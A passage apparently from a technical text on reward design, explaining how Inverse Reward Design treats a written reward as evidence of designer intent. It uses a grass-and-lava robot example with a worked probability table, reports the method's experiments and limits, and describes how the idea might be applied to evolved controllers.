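$$aN + b(T-N) = bT + (a-b)N.$$

With $T$ fixed and $a$ greater than $b$, the total always rises with $N$. Every such pair of $a$ and $b$ ranks the controllers in the same order, so the choice of pair does not affect an evolutionary algorithm that selects by rank, although it made a large difference to Q-learning.

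This is a good reason not to demand one training reward for all learners and environments, but a reward may still need justification beyond one arena. Singh and colleagues averaged each reward's results over worlds with the food, water or boxes in different corners. A reward could do well only by capturing facts common to all of them, such as the need to drink before eating, while each agent learned the locations for itself. Under their framework, the designer must therefore specify which set of environments the reward is for.

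Unlike the training reward, the task measure has to remain correct when the learner changes. Meals are still the goal even if a better algorithm no longer needs a reward for opening boxes. A designer can therefore let the training reward vary while requiring the task measure to hold more widely.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Even a careful designer cannot think of every environment. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that in situations the designer never considered, a robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted rather than take it literally. The robot should infer which intentions could have led someone to write that reward for the training environment.

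Their example is a robot that has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward to match. The robot later comes across lava, which the designer forgot about. The reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

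$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*}\cdot\phi(\xi)\right]\right).$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the list of weights the designer wrote, $w^*$ is the weights that would express the true intention, and $\tilde M$ is the training environment. The robot takes a route $\xi$ through that environment under the written reward, and $\phi(\xi)$ counts what it meets on the way, such as grass cells. A higher $\beta$ means more confidence in the designer's skill. Bayes' rule turns this formula into a probability for each possible intention.

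Suppose the training yard has a straight route over four cells of grass and a detour over six cells of dirt. The designer writes −1 for dirt and −3 for grass, so the robot takes the detour. The designer could have had any of three intentions, equally likely at the start. To keep the sum short, let $\beta = 1$ and assume the designer could have written only two rewards, one leading to each route.

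| Possible intention | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Value of straight route | Value of detour | Probability after seeing the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass, ignore lava | −1 | −3 | 0 | −12 | −6 | 47% |
| Avoid grass and lava | −1 | −3 | −50 | −12 | −6 | 47% |
| Treat grass like dirt, ignore lava | −1 | −1 | 0 | −4 | −6 | 6% |

The third intention becomes unlikely because a designer who did not mind grass would probably have written a reward that sent the robot straight across. The first two stay equally likely because they lead to the same behaviour in the yard, which has no lava.

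In a new yard, the short route crosses two cells of dirt and two of lava, and the detour again crosses six of dirt. The literal reward is −2 for the short route and −6 for the detour, so a literal robot drives into the lava. A cautious robot compares the worst value of each route under the three intentions, which is −102 for the short route and −6 for the detour, so it takes the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps where 5% of the test cells were lava. Their robot reliably avoided lava when the program had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. It also avoided lava in a harder version, where 50 numbers described each cell and none of them identified lava. It did less well when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The written reward then depended on the labels, which are not a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, so the program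 had more difficulty inferring which weights the designer might have intended.

Another experiment used two sensors whose readings matched on the training terrain but differed on lava, which looked like the target in one sensor's readings. The written reward could not show which sensor the designer trusted, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

The method has several limits:

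- **It avoids good surprises as well as bad ones.** If the unknown terrain might be worth +50 or −50, a robot that plans for the worst case will avoid it even if it is gold. Planning for the average would not help, because the two values cancel and the robot would ignore the unknown terrain altogether.
- **The true intention has to be among the candidates.** The experiments used weighted sums of features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, no weighted sum might express the real preference.
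- **It requires a lot of planning.** The program has to work out how a robot would behave under many possible rewards, which was feasible on small grids.
- **It assumes a simple kind of human error.** Real mistakes can be systematic. Most of the participants studied by Booth and colleagues judged each state separately and overlooked how rewards add up.

Designing the cautious planner involved some trial and error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several versions on the two simpler types of map and used the best one in the main experiment, which included those types. The results on the harder maps are therefore a better test of the method.

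The method can also discard a justified term. Suppose the designer wrote a penalty of −50 for lava, but the training yard contained none. Since the penalty made no difference to behaviour in that yard, the formula would treat it as uninformative. The formula therefore suits a designer who tunes weights by watching robots in one arena better than it suits one who derives them from the task. For the formula to take the penalty into account, the designer would have to include an environment with lava in $\tilde M$, even if no robot trained there.

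Two papers build on the idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, then looks for an intention that explains them all. This was easier for the designer and gave better results than writing a single reward for all the environments. In the lava example, a second reward written for a yard with lava would make the two intentions that ignore lava unlikely. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the possible intentions need not have the same form as the written rewards, so the designer can write a simple reward while the program considers more complicated intentions.

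An evolved controller could not use this approach directly. The robot in the lava example plans a new route in each yard by consulting a set of possible rewards, whereas an evolved network usually doesn't store its fitness function or plan in this way. A designer could instead apply the idea during evolution, by scoring each controller under several plausible intentions and using its lowest score for selection. But the training arenas would have to contain some unfamiliar terrain, because otherwise a controller that would avoid it and one that would drive into it would score the same.
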